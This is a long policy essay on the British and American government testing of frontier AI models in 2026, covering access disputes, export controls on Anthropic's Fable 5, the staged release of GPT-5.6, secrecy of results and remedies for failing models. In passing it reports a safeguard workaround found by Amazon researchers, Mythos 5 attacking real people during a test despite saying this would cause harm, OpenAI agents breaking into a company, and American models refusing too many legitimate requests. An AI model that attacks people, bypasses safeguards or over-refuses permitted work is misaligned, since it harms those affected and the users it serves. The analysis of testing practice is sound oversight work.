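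Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count 17 days between the Politico report and the return of access, and conclude that AISI can no longer take privileged access for granted. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, went further, writing in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth".

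There is no public evidence that the White House or Anthropic was punishing AISI for its findings. The official explanation was about who should see the models first. But a tester that has lost access once has a reason to avoid annoying the people who control access.

AISI does not seem to have given in to this pressure during the dispute. It published the Astra finding four days after the Politico report, while access was still in doubt. On 23 October, eleven days after Narayan's announcement, it published an investigation of Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had attacked real people during one of AISI's own tests. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often attacked even when, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. It found similar behaviour in other companies'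 models. If AISI had wanted to please Anthropic, it could easily have delayed this report for a few months.

Voluntary access can distort AISI's overall results even if it reports each one honestly. Suppose developers have ten new models and four have a serious fault. If AISI tests all ten, it finds the fault in 40%. If the developers hold back two of the faulty models, AISI finds it in two out of eight, or 25%. There is no evidence that developers have chosen models in this way, but they could. A large American bank, by contrast, can't skip the Federal Reserve's stress test even if it expects a bad result.

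### Ministers who want growth, and staff from industry

AISI's place in government may also put pressure on it. In July 2026 it moved to the Cabinet Office, along with responsibility for AI strategy and for the civil service's own use of AI. The Cabinet Office also announced a new AI Taskforce to pursue AI's opportunities for "growth, prosperity and public sector transformation". If AISI finds a serious fault in a model that civil servants are about to adopt, the finding will embarrass its own department.

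In September the government appointed Jade Leung, who had co-written the statement that AISI never endorses models, as AISI's vice-chair and the taskforce's security adviser (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Her dual role could make AISI more sensitive to the government's plans for growth, or bring AISI's warnings to the people making those plans. Narayan holds his post jointly in the Cabinet Office and the business department, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*.

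AISI already faced this conflict under its previous parent department, the science ministry, which also promoted the British technology industry and launched a £500 million fund for domestic AI companies in April 2026. The Federal Reserve has a similar conflict because it supervises banks and also wants them to lend.

AISI also has close ties to industry. It recruited from Google DeepMind and other leading laboratories, which CEPA says helped to build trust with the companies. It has research partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft, whose models it may have to criticise. Testing advanced models would be hard without people who have built them, but staff who hope to return to a laboratory may be reluctant to antagonise it.

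The clearest public complaint about such ties concerns ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, asked the government how Matt Clifford could remain ARIA's chair while taking a senior role at Anthropic. ARIA doesn't test models, so the case is evidence of close connections between British AI policy and the industry, but not of any effect on AISI's results.

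### The pull towards alarm

A testing body can also gain from frightening people. Newspapers around the world covered the Zero Energy result, which they probably wouldn't have done if every model had failed. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the decision to set up AISI looks shrewder with each passing day, and they mention headlines about AI agents hacking governments and terrorists trying to use chatbots. The British government committed £240 million to AISI in 2025, according to Reporter.gr's *«Μπλόκο» σε OpenAI και Anthropic πριν δώσουν νέα μοντέλα AI στη Βρετανία*. The most alarming evaluations came later, so they can't explain that funding, but they will help AISI argue for more.

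AISI's description of Zero Energy shows how this might work. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI calling the result "a floor, not a ceiling", since the models might do better with larger budgets, better tools or human help. But other features of the test made it easier than a real attack, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several from AISI's technical report. No human defenders were watching the network, AISI had turned off one of Windows' main protections for technical reasons, and a misconfigured router let the models skip a stage of the attack. The result is a floor for what the models can do under those conditions, but it may overstate what they could do to a well-run company.

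AISI disclosed all of this itself, which it would have had less reason to do if it were determined to frighten people. It has also tended to underestimate AI progress in its forecasts. It estimated in November 2025 that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, shortened this to 4.7 months in February 2026, and found in May that the newest models had exceeded that trend too, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. Its prediction about Zero Energy was wrong in the same direction.

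### What softened results would look like

If AISI were softening its results, the signs might include:

- independent testers repeatedly finding serious faults soon after AISI had reported few or none
- drafts that became milder after a developer read them
- less time spent attacking the models of companies that cooperate
- long delays in publishing bad results but not good ones
- staff who resigned and complained of pressure

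None of these has become public so far. In 2026, AISI published unwelcome findings about OpenAI and Anthropic while it depended on both for access, which is evidence to the contrary.

The absence of such signs would be more reassuring if outsiders could see more of AISI's work. Ilott and Leung wrote that AISI couldn't release all its results because they often contain sensitive material. It had evaluated 16 models by November 2024 and more than 30 a year later, but Raconteur counted only two detailed evaluations of named models, those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. AISI has published more in 2026, but outsiders can't tell whether the unpublished results are milder or worse. Parliament could ask in private, but in September 2026 Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to de Zoete that his committee of MPs had requested a meeting with AISI almost two months earlier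 and still had no workable date.

AISI can test open-weight models without anyone's permission, so they offer a better check on whether it goes easy on companies that control access to their models. If it did, it should judge those companies' models more gently than open-weight models of similar ability. It has not done so on cyber skills. In 2026 it reported that open models performed about as well as closed ones released four to seven months earlier, so it rated the newest closed models as more dangerous. But this covers only capabilities, where a high score may make the developer look good. A fairer check would compare how long AISI's attackers spend on each company's safeguards and how often they get through.

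## How did US reviews of AI models in 2026 come to be read as approval?

Like AISI, CAISI cannot stop a company from releasing a model. The Commerce Department, of which CAISI is a small part, has that power and used it in June 2026. Within four weeks, American officials forced one leading model off the market, let it return, and persuaded OpenAI to release another in stages. They then contradicted each other about whether the government had approved anything.

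### An executive order that disclaimed licensing

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, after weeks of argument inside his administration over how strict it should be. In early May the White House was reportedly considering pre-clearance, which would require developers to get the government's consent before releasing a model (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). An earlier draft of the order reportedly gave officials 90 days to review new models (Gizmodo, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*).

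Trump's final order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is milder. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to build a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking, set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could choose those partners together with officials. NIST, CAISI's parent, had only a consultative role.

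The threshold determines which models get a closer look and isn't a pass mark. It concerns only hacking, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would fall below it.

The order's section on testing ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order creates no licensing power, but it does not ban licensing, and a later clause preserves every power that departments already had by law. One of those powers is export control, which lets the Commerce Department restrict what American companies supply to foreigners. The department used it ten days after the order.

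### The withdrawal and return of Fable 5

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public only days before. Fable 5 has the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered to selected organisations, but has extra safeguards that stop it from answering certain questions about hacking and biology. Officials then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round the safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

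Accounts of the flaw differ. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* relays Anthropic's account that the researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* describes a worse flaw. It says Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that opened up the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. The government apparently published no test results of its own, so outsiders can't tell which account is more accurate.

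Anthropic objected that no developer can make a model's safeguards unbreakable, and that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) describes two weeks of intensive talks. On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic that it could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". On 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a filter to block the reported technique, the department lifted the controls on Fable 5 as well. *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (Axios, 2026) reports that the public had been without Fable 5 for 18 days.

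Lutnick announced that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5 to ensure alignment across the US Government". He seems to have used "alignment" to mean agreement among agencies. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) took him to mean that the model was aligned with American interests, which is a much larger claim. Lutnick did not say what standard Fable 5 had met.

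### The staged release of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still off the market, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director under Sean Cairncross and the Office of Science and Technology Policy under Michael Kratsios, asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. According to Axios, this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The framework that Trump had ordered didn't exist yet, so officials and companies improvised the procedure.

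OpenAI began a limited preview on 26 June. Press reports described the first customers as government-approved, while OpenAI called them "trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government". Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI presented the arrangement as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer CAISI's questions.

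On 7 July, Axios' *Scoop* reported that the administration had given OpenAI the green light for a broad launch. A White House official denied it, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about when and how widely to release a model "rest entirely with the companies". OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July.

### Had the government approved anything?

Lutnick and the White House official were talking about different models, and taken literally, they could both be right. Anthropic needed the government's permission between 12 and 30 June because the Commerce Department had issued a binding order. OpenAI had agreed to a request that it could lawfully have refused.

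Refusing to limit GPT-5.6 would have been risky for OpenAI. According to Bove, Politico reported that the administration had asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily and that Anthropic had resisted. By the time OpenAI agreed to the limits, it knew what the government could do to a company that refused. But a source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the Fable 5 order. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also told staff that he hoped to release the model widely a couple of weeks after the preview, and it came out 13 days after. That timing is equally consistent with the government deciding when OpenAI could launch and with OpenAI following its own plan.

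Two days after the denial, Quartz (2026) still wrote that the administration had "approved a broad release". The companies had little reason to correct this. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would rather hear that the government is satisfied than that it has no opinion. Officials also gain from the ambiguity, since they can take credit for a release that goes well and point to the disclaimer if one goes badly. CyberScoop reported that Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under President George W. Bush, welcomed the return of Anthropic's models but said the affair illustrated the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

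People came to read the reviews as approval more because of the restrictions than because of the tests. Once officials have taken a model off the market, or limited it to a short list of customers, letting everyone have it looks like approval, whatever the testers found. If the Commerce Department had not restricted Fable 5, few people would have thought that a model needed the government's consent.

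### The instruction to stop publishing

Published test results would have let outsiders judge what the reviews had established. But on 9 June, three days before the Fable 5 order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out Trump's executive order. The Journal relied on unnamed sources. Gizmodo's summary of the story added that CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing its results within government.

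Members of both parties complained. In a letter dated 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that published findings help other researchers and help American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. On 13 August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to Lutnick to ask why officials had blocked CAISI's reports and why CAISI had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026).

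CAISI kept publishing after June. On 17 July it published its assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model (CAISI, 2026). On 23 July CAISI and AISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), about a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and they updated it on 12 August. Either the pause had exceptions or officials relaxed it.

An exception for Chinese models is the more likely explanation. GLM-5.2 was already free to download and Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3 the same way, so the reports revealed no American company's secrets. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration had also told CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models "as appropriate". AISI might well have published the Kimi K3 results even if CAISI had not.

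Khanna had a narrower complaint about these reports. According to the press, CAISI no longer published its findings on whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party propaganda or censor their answers, although the Action Plan specifically asked for this research. In March, NIST (2026) still included "DeepSeek Models Advance CCP Narratives" in a presentation of CAISI's work.

No further assessment of a named model appears to have followed the August update. In November, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. Scale AI did publish results that autumn from its chemistry questions, which CAISI had helped develop.

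### Five Chinese models and two American ones

The table lists CAISI's assessments of particular developers' models, and leaves out benchmarks, guidelines and blog posts.

| Date | Models assessed | Developer | Publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic, US | with AISI |
| Late 2024 | o1 | OpenAI, US | with AISI |
| September 2025 | Several DeepSeek models | DeepSeek, China | CAISI alone |
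| November 2025 (tests) | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI, China | CAISI alone |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek, China | CAISI alone |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai, China | CAISI alone |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI, China | with AISI |

Both published assessments of American models date from the Biden administration, and all five reports published under Trump cover Chinese models. By early May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations but had published five of these seven reports, so it had left most of its work unpublished even before anyone told it to stop publishing.

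The June instruction therefore changed less than the reaction suggests, at least for American models. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) reports that CAISI's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests. CAISI needs no agreement to report on Chinese open-weight models. NIST's list of CAISI's duties includes searching for vulnerabilities, hidden backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, but has no matching item for American ones.

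Reports about Chinese models can reassure people about American ones. CAISI found, for example, that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American comparison models. A reader could easily mistake this for a finding that the American models were safe.

But the Kimi K3 report also contains bad news about American models. Its testers ran the models on The Last Ones, the simulated company network that AISI had used to test Claude Mythos Preview. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. Another test asked models to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The strongest models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

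The report did not name the American models behind those averages. Its testers had switched off those models' safeguards, which stay on in the public versions. They assessed Kimi K3's safeguards and found that these didn't stop it from attempting attacks. So the report is good evidence that American models are better at hacking, but it contains no test of whether their safeguards work.

### The case for secrecy

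The administration had serious reasons to keep some results secret. According to the Journal, the instruction followed growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. An attacker may learn how to use a model from a detailed report on how it breaks into a network, and a foreign spy agency could use a ranking of models by hacking ability to choose which one to steal. The NSA's tests may also draw on software flaws unknown outside government. If officials published the threshold for a covered frontier model, developers could train a model to score just below it. Budd, who wanted more published, accepted that the NSA's expertise was needed and that leading models posed real risks to national security.

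Some of what the government withheld is harder to justify as a way to keep information from hackers. AISI has regularly published success rates for hacking tests without publishing the instructions an attacker would need, and CAISI did the same for Kimi K3. Knowing whether a Chinese model censors its answers is useful to its customers but of little use to a hacker.

The framework that the order called for is another example. The White House announced on 3 August that it was final, but had not disclosed the document, the metrics or the date companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Some of the metrics may deserve to be kept secret, but the start date and the rules for dealing with companies don't seem to. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether a release followed the framework.

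### Who CAISI answers to

CAISI lacked stable leadership through the summer. The administration removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became its head in April. Chris Fall took over and resigned in July, after about three months. Khanna wrote in his letter that Fall had resigned and, a page later, that the White House had forced him out. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became acting head of CAISI, which still had no permanent head in November. AP put CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. In September, its recruitment page showed that none of its six teams was hiring.

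That page, NIST's *Careers at CAISI*, describes CAISI as reporting directly to the NIST director. Other evidence suggests it also answers to the White House. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move there and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage CAISI. In November, two former officials told AP that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The sources for both reports are anonymous, but both describe CAISI staff reporting to the White House.

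A White House official told The Information that the move would solve coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Others told AP that testers closer to the president might gain influence and perhaps money. These arguments are reasonable if the aim is discovery, because a tester who finds a serious fault needs someone to act on it quickly, and in June the people who could act were spread over several agencies.

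But the offices run by Kratsios and Cairncross had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, and Cairncross's office was also reportedly behind the September request to keep new models from AISI. If these officials have supported a release, a CAISI tester who finds a fault in the model has to tell her superiors that they were wrong. Critics quoted by AP fear that officials could alter or mute such findings to please the technology industry, though there is no public evidence that this has happened. The Federal Reserve's staff also work for officials who want particular results, but Barr could vote against his colleagues and publish his reasons. Nobody at CAISI has a comparable way to disagree in public.

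### What a release tells an outsider

For most American models, then, the only result of a government review that the public can see is that the model goes on sale. How much people can learn from that depends on what would have happened if the review had gone badly.

Suppose 20 of every 100 powerful new models have a serious fault, and government testers can find 14 of the 20. If developers need approval, they must repair those 14 faults before release, and 6 of the 100 models on sale are still faulty. If developers don't need approval and ignore the testers' findings, 20 are faulty. In both cases, the public sees 100 models that went on sale after government testing.

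Someone who takes Lutnick's word "approve" as the general rule will therefore put the risk at 6%, while someone who believes the White House official may put it at 20%. Someone who thinks the two are equally likely to be right will say 13%. The real gap is probably smaller, because developers fix many faults voluntarily, as OpenAI did with the flaws AISI found in GPT-5.

Outsiders also don't know how good the testers are. If the testers find only 4 of the 20 faulty models, the other 16 stay faulty even when developers must repair everything the testers report, and approval means very little. Investors in 2009 could check the Federal Reserve's loss estimates against their own, but customers can't make a similar check on CAISI's unpublished tests.

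The withdrawal of Fable 5 showed that the government would act on a fault in a leading American model, which makes it more reasonable to think officials would have held back GPT-5.6 if they had found something as bad. But the Commerce Department acted on a report by Amazon's researchers, so the episode is little evidence of what government testers can find for themselves. The dispute was also about hacking, so a hospital that read "approved" in July had no grounds for thinking that officials had checked whether Fable 5 gives sound medical advice.

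Outsiders sometimes learn more from Britain's AISI than from US agencies. For example, AISI published its finding about GPT-6 Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing the model. US agencies had probably examined Astra too, since stated US policy is to examine new models first. If they found the same fault, they don't appear to have announced it.

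## Does a bad AI test result set off anything like a bank run?

A supervisor who keeps quiet about a weak bank has a serious defence, because announcing the weakness could start a run that makes the bank fail. Someone who tests AI models can't use that defence, because a model doesn't become more dangerous when people stop using it. If a hospital learns that a model gives dangerous advice about drug doses and stops using it, the model endangers fewer patients.

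Depositors run because everyone who withdraws leaves less for those who wait. A customer who cancels an AI subscription takes nothing from the other customers, so nobody gains by being the first to leave. A developer can still lose enough customers to go out of business, but so can a firm in any industry.

### The hundred banks as a hundred models

The example of the 100 banks changes when AI models take their place. Suppose 60 of 100 new models are sound and 40 have a serious fault. As with the banks, each faulty model in use does 6 units of damage. Developers hold back any model that fails its test until they have repaired it. Each delay makes people wait longer for something useful, which does 1 unit of damage, compared with 10 for a bank run.

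A test that finds all 40 faulty models now leads to a total loss of 40. The vague test, which was best for the banks, passes 20 of the faulty models and leads to a total loss of 140, with 20 from the delays and 120 from the faults.

| False passes | Total cost with banks | Total cost with AI models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 40 |
| 10 | 360 | 90 |
| 20 | 320 | 140 |
| 40 | 1,000 | 240 |

In banking, each false pass up to the twentieth reduced losses by 4. In AI testing, each one increases losses by 5, so the tester should find as many faults as it can.

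A harsh test may also fail some sound models. If it wrongly fails 10 of the 60, the cost rises from 40 to 50, and developers can release those models after a second test. Wrongly failing 10 banks would have caused 10 runs and added 100 to the cost, and a bank that collapses in a run seldom gets a second test.

These numbers are invented, and the result holds only if a delay does less damage than a fault. If the damage from holding a model back were more than 6, each false pass would reduce the total again, as it did with the banks. The argument for vagueness would therefore apply again if something other than a run made bad news about AI that damaging.

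### How customers and investors reacted to bad news

OpenAI gave its own model one of the most prominent bad grades of 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability under its safety rules. *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that it had. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI had never put a model at that level before. It released Astra on 3 September, with extra safeguards.

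Press coverage does not seem to have linked the announcement to any fall in share prices. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI's shares don't trade publicly and investors can react only by trading shares in its partners and backers.

OpenAI's customers don't seem to have fled either. On 29 September, CNA's *OpenAI's annualized recurring revenue nears $70 billion, source says* reported one unnamed source's claim that annualized revenue, roughly a month's revenue multiplied by 12, had risen by more than 70% since July. Nine days later, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put it at $50 billion. If the July figure was correct, it had grown by only about 20%, but if the July figure was too high by the same proportion, it had still grown by about 70%. Both estimates cover the whole summer, so they can't show what customers did because of the verdict.

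The test result may even have attracted some customers, since a model that is very good at finding software flaws is probably good at other programming too. Price probably mattered more to most customers. Reporter.gr's *OpenAI εναντίον Anthropic*, relaying a Financial Times story about Astra's launch, reports that demand for Anthropic's best model was levelling off because users were turning to cheaper ones.

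Investors did react strongly on 14 September, though not to a test result. Over the weekend Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for the industry to slow down for the sake of safety. Altman had agreed, and had also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company and one of OpenAI's largest backers, closed 10.7% lower, according to Mint's *SoftBank share price tumbles 14%*. SK Hynix, which makes memory chips, fell by more than 5%. In Daily Excelsior's *Asian shares are mixed, OpenAI investor SoftBank shares plunge*, an analyst at Morningstar suggested that investors probably feared regulators would slow AI development. If he was right, the prospect of delay worried the same investors who had apparently taken the news of Astra's hacking ability calmly two weeks earlier.

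On 28 September OpenAI cancelled the release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own tests raised safety concerns. Shares in the security company Palo Alto Networks rose 4.6% that day, and two of its competitors also gained. The cause is unclear. Investors may have expected more demand for protection against AI, but Asianet Newsable's *PANW, CRWD, ZS Lead Nasdaq-100 Gains* (2026) reports that the chipmaker Nvidia had just launched a safety platform with more than 100 partners, including Palo Alto Networks. The next day Oracle, which supplies computing capacity to OpenAI, rose 5.3% on the report about OpenAI's revenue, so the cancellation evidently did not frighten investors for long.

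There is even less evidence about how customers respond to assessments of Chinese models. In his June letter, Senator Budd praised CAISI's findings about DeepSeek's models but gave no example of a business that had switched because of them. In August, after CAISI had published several unfavourable reports, five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) still worried that customers would move to Chinese models because they were cheap and easy to deploy. The senators evidently did not think the reports had put many customers off.

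### Could a rival gain from the delay?

The same five senators made the strongest argument that bad news about American models is harmful. They wrote that if the government can suddenly restrict a model for reasons it doesn't publish, customers at home and abroad will protect themselves by adopting Chinese models. As evidence, they wrote that a Chinese company's share price roughly doubled after the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic on 12 June.

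The letter doesn't name the company or give a source. If it was Z.ai, investors had another reason to buy, because Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the same month. The government had also restricted Anthropic's models without publishing any test results, so the episode is evidence about the harm from sudden, secret restrictions. The senators wanted more openness and asked the administration to explain its standards and how a company could challenge a decision.

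But their worry about rivals is reasonable, and rivals can change the result of the example. Suppose that whenever a developer holds back a faulty model, all of its customers turn to a foreign model with the same fault. Holding the model back then causes a loss of 7, which is 1 for the delay and 6 for the damage that happens anyway, while releasing it causes a loss of only 6. The vague test is better again, with a total loss of 260 against 280 for the test that finds every fault. The tester should still prefer to find every fault unless more than five-sixths of the damage reappears elsewhere.

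For hacking, the share was probably well below that in mid-2026, because the Chinese model Kimi K3 got much less far than the best American models in the attack that AISI and CAISI simulated. A criminal who couldn't use an American model would have had to settle for a weaker one. For faults that don't depend on unusual capability, such as bad medical advice, a foreign replacement could easily be as harmful. Customers can avoid a bad replacement only if someone also tests it and publishes the result, so the risk that they will switch is a reason for testers to publish more.

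### Does distrust slow useful adoption?

Bad news about some models might also make people avoid the good ones. In the example, even if the 40 failures led people to put off using all 60 sound models, the total loss would be 100, still less than the 140 from the vague test. But this holds only if delays do little harm. If each delay caused a loss of 2 instead of 1, the total would be 200 with general distrust and 160 with the vague test.

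People are more likely to distrust every model if they can't tell which ones failed. When AISI reported breaking the safeguards of 22 models without naming them, readers had as much reason to avoid the best of the 22 as the worst. A tester who worries about slowing adoption should name both the models that passed and the models that failed.

Astra's dangerous abilities did lead to safeguards that could interrupt its customers' work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse, including work unrelated to security. In ChatGPT, a user might have to approve a flagged action before the model continued. If a customer had built Astra into its own software, the task would stop. The five senators described a more serious case from July, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company during a test.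 That company had to use a Chinese model to investigate because American ones refused too many of its requests.

However, the safeguards caused these problems, which would have been the same if OpenAI had kept its verdict on Astra secret. Customers would only have found it harder to understand why their work kept stopping.

### Could a bad result spread to lenders?

The closest parallel to a run would involve the money behind AI rather than the models. CNA reported that Anthropic lost $42 billion in 2025 and expects to spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure over a decade. An analyst quoted in the same story said OpenAI accounted for about half of the computing capacity Oracle had contracted to supply. SoftBank's total investment in OpenAI was due to approach $65 billion by October. SoftBank had arranged a $10 billion loan linked to its stake and planned to borrow another ¥1 trillion,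 about $6.5 billion, from retail investors.

If a bad test result delayed an important model and investors marked down OpenAI's value, SoftBank's lenders might demand repayment, which could force SoftBank to sell assets. Prices would then fall further, and other lenders might stop financing AI companies because they expected everyone else to stop, which would make the bad news self-fulfilling.

This chain of events is conjecture. The news reports describe large debts but no lender in difficulty. The loan also looks small compared with the stake. If the whole stake secures the loan, the stake's value would have to fall to less than a sixth of what SoftBank paid before the lenders lost money, although they could ask for more collateral much earlier. Shareholders can't start a run as depositors can, because they can't ask the company for their money back. They have to find someone willing to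 buy their shares.

Even if the danger is real, hiding faults in AI models would be a poor way to deal with it. Financial supervisors can make lenders hold more capital against loans to AI companies without knowing any test results. A tester who gave a faulty model a lenient result to protect lenders would leave the public with both the model and the debts.

### What can a tester reasonably keep secret?

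Publishing the details of a bad result can make a model more dangerous. If a tester explains how to get past a model's safeguards, attackers who could never have found the method themselves can use it until the developer fixes the fault. The method may also work on other companies' models, so withholding the faulty model doesn't make the method safe to publish.

Testers and developers are already careful with such details. AISI wrote in 2024 that it shared information about removing safeguards and getting harmful help from models only with staff who needed it. It was still working out how to share findings that might affect national security, even with the developer. In September 2026, OpenAI publicly reported that Astra had found and used two previously unknown software flaws during a test. It did not describe the flaws, which it was reporting privately to the software's maintainers.

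OpenAI's announcement shows that a verdict and its details can be published separately. Attackers learned from it that Astra could break into well-protected systems, but not how, and defenders learned that they should prepare for such attacks. For most faults, the tester can publish the verdict immediately and the method after the fault is fixed, but a method that would help someone make a biological weapon may have to stay secret permanently.

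A tester should sometimes delay even its verdict, because announcing an unrepaired hole in the safeguards of a model already on sale will encourage people to look for it. Anthropic needed less than three weeks to train a filter against the technique that Amazon's researchers had found in Fable 5. A tester could reasonably keep a similar fault secret for that long if the model stayed on sale. But if the tester always waited for a repair, a developer could keep the verdict secret forever by never making one. The tester should therefore set a date in advance on which it will publish whether or not the fault has been repaired. There is much less reason to wait if the model is still unreleased.

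Testers have another, stronger reason to keep verdicts private when developers can refuse testing. Suppose that publishing verdicts makes the developers of 20 of the 40 faulty models refuse testing and release them anyway. Each of those 20 causes a loss of 6 and each of the other 20 a loss of 1, for a total of 140, the same as under the vague test. If developers would accept private verdicts and act on all of them, the total would be only 40. A tester who needs developers' consent might therefore do more good by keeping verdicts private, provided developers hold back faulty models even when no outsider knows about the fault. Outsiders can't check this unless verdicts are published.

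Publishing its results has done AISI little harm so far. It reported Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks in September 2026, and OpenAI later let it test GPT-6.2 Astra as well.

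## What can be done with an AI model that fails a test?

When a bank falls short in a stress test, supervisors can say how much more capital it needs. The example bank ends the harsher scenario with $2.5 billion of capital, $0.2 billion below the $2.7 billion minimum, and anyone can check later whether it has raised the money.

The reason the bank fell short doesn't matter much. If the supervisors expected losses on its mortgages and the losses come from its loans to property developers instead, the new $0.2 billion absorbs them just as well. Capital therefore protects a bank against some of the supervisors' mistakes as well as the weaknesses they found. If private investors won't supply it, a government can, as the US Treasury offered to do in 2009.

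More capital almost completely fixes the fault that stress tests are meant to find, but it doesn't fix every problem a bank can have. Dexia had plenty of capital on paper and still ran out of cash, and selling more shares would not have fixed the way Citigroup projected its losses in 2014.

AI has no equivalent of the capital a bank can raise after failing a stress test. A model that helps people break into computer networks needs a different repair from one that gives bad medical advice, and there is no agreed unit for measuring how far either model falls short. A developer can pay researchers to work on the fault, but they may not succeed.

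### Who can order a remedy

AISI and CAISI can't order anything. The table shows who can.

| Remedy | Who can require it | How to measure its effect | What it leaves unrepaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| New filter | Developer, European Commission | Share of known attacks blocked and of harmless requests refused | The model's abilities, and attacks that nobody has found |
| Retraining | Developer, European Commission | Repeat the failed test on the new version | Faults outside the test, and any that the retraining adds |
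| Restricted access | Developer, European Commission, US Commerce Department (for foreign users) | Check who can still use the model | What the remaining users can do with it |
| Delay | Developer, European Commission in urgent cases | Repeat the test before release | Everything, unless someone uses the time for repairs |
| Withdrawal | Developer, European Commission | Check whether people can still get the model | Copies that people have already downloaded |

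Only the first two change how the model responds. The others limit how many people the fault can affect, which may be the best anyone can do at short notice.

A filter takes time to get right. Before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it had no precise way to block dangerous biology questions. Waiting for one would have delayed the model by weeks or months, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, so the company chose a very broad filter that also blocked many harmless questions. Over the following weeks, it rewrote the filter's rules with advice from experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the filter. Axios reported in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that the company adjusted its safety measures again when it released Fable 5.1 in September.

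### The repair of Claude Fable 5

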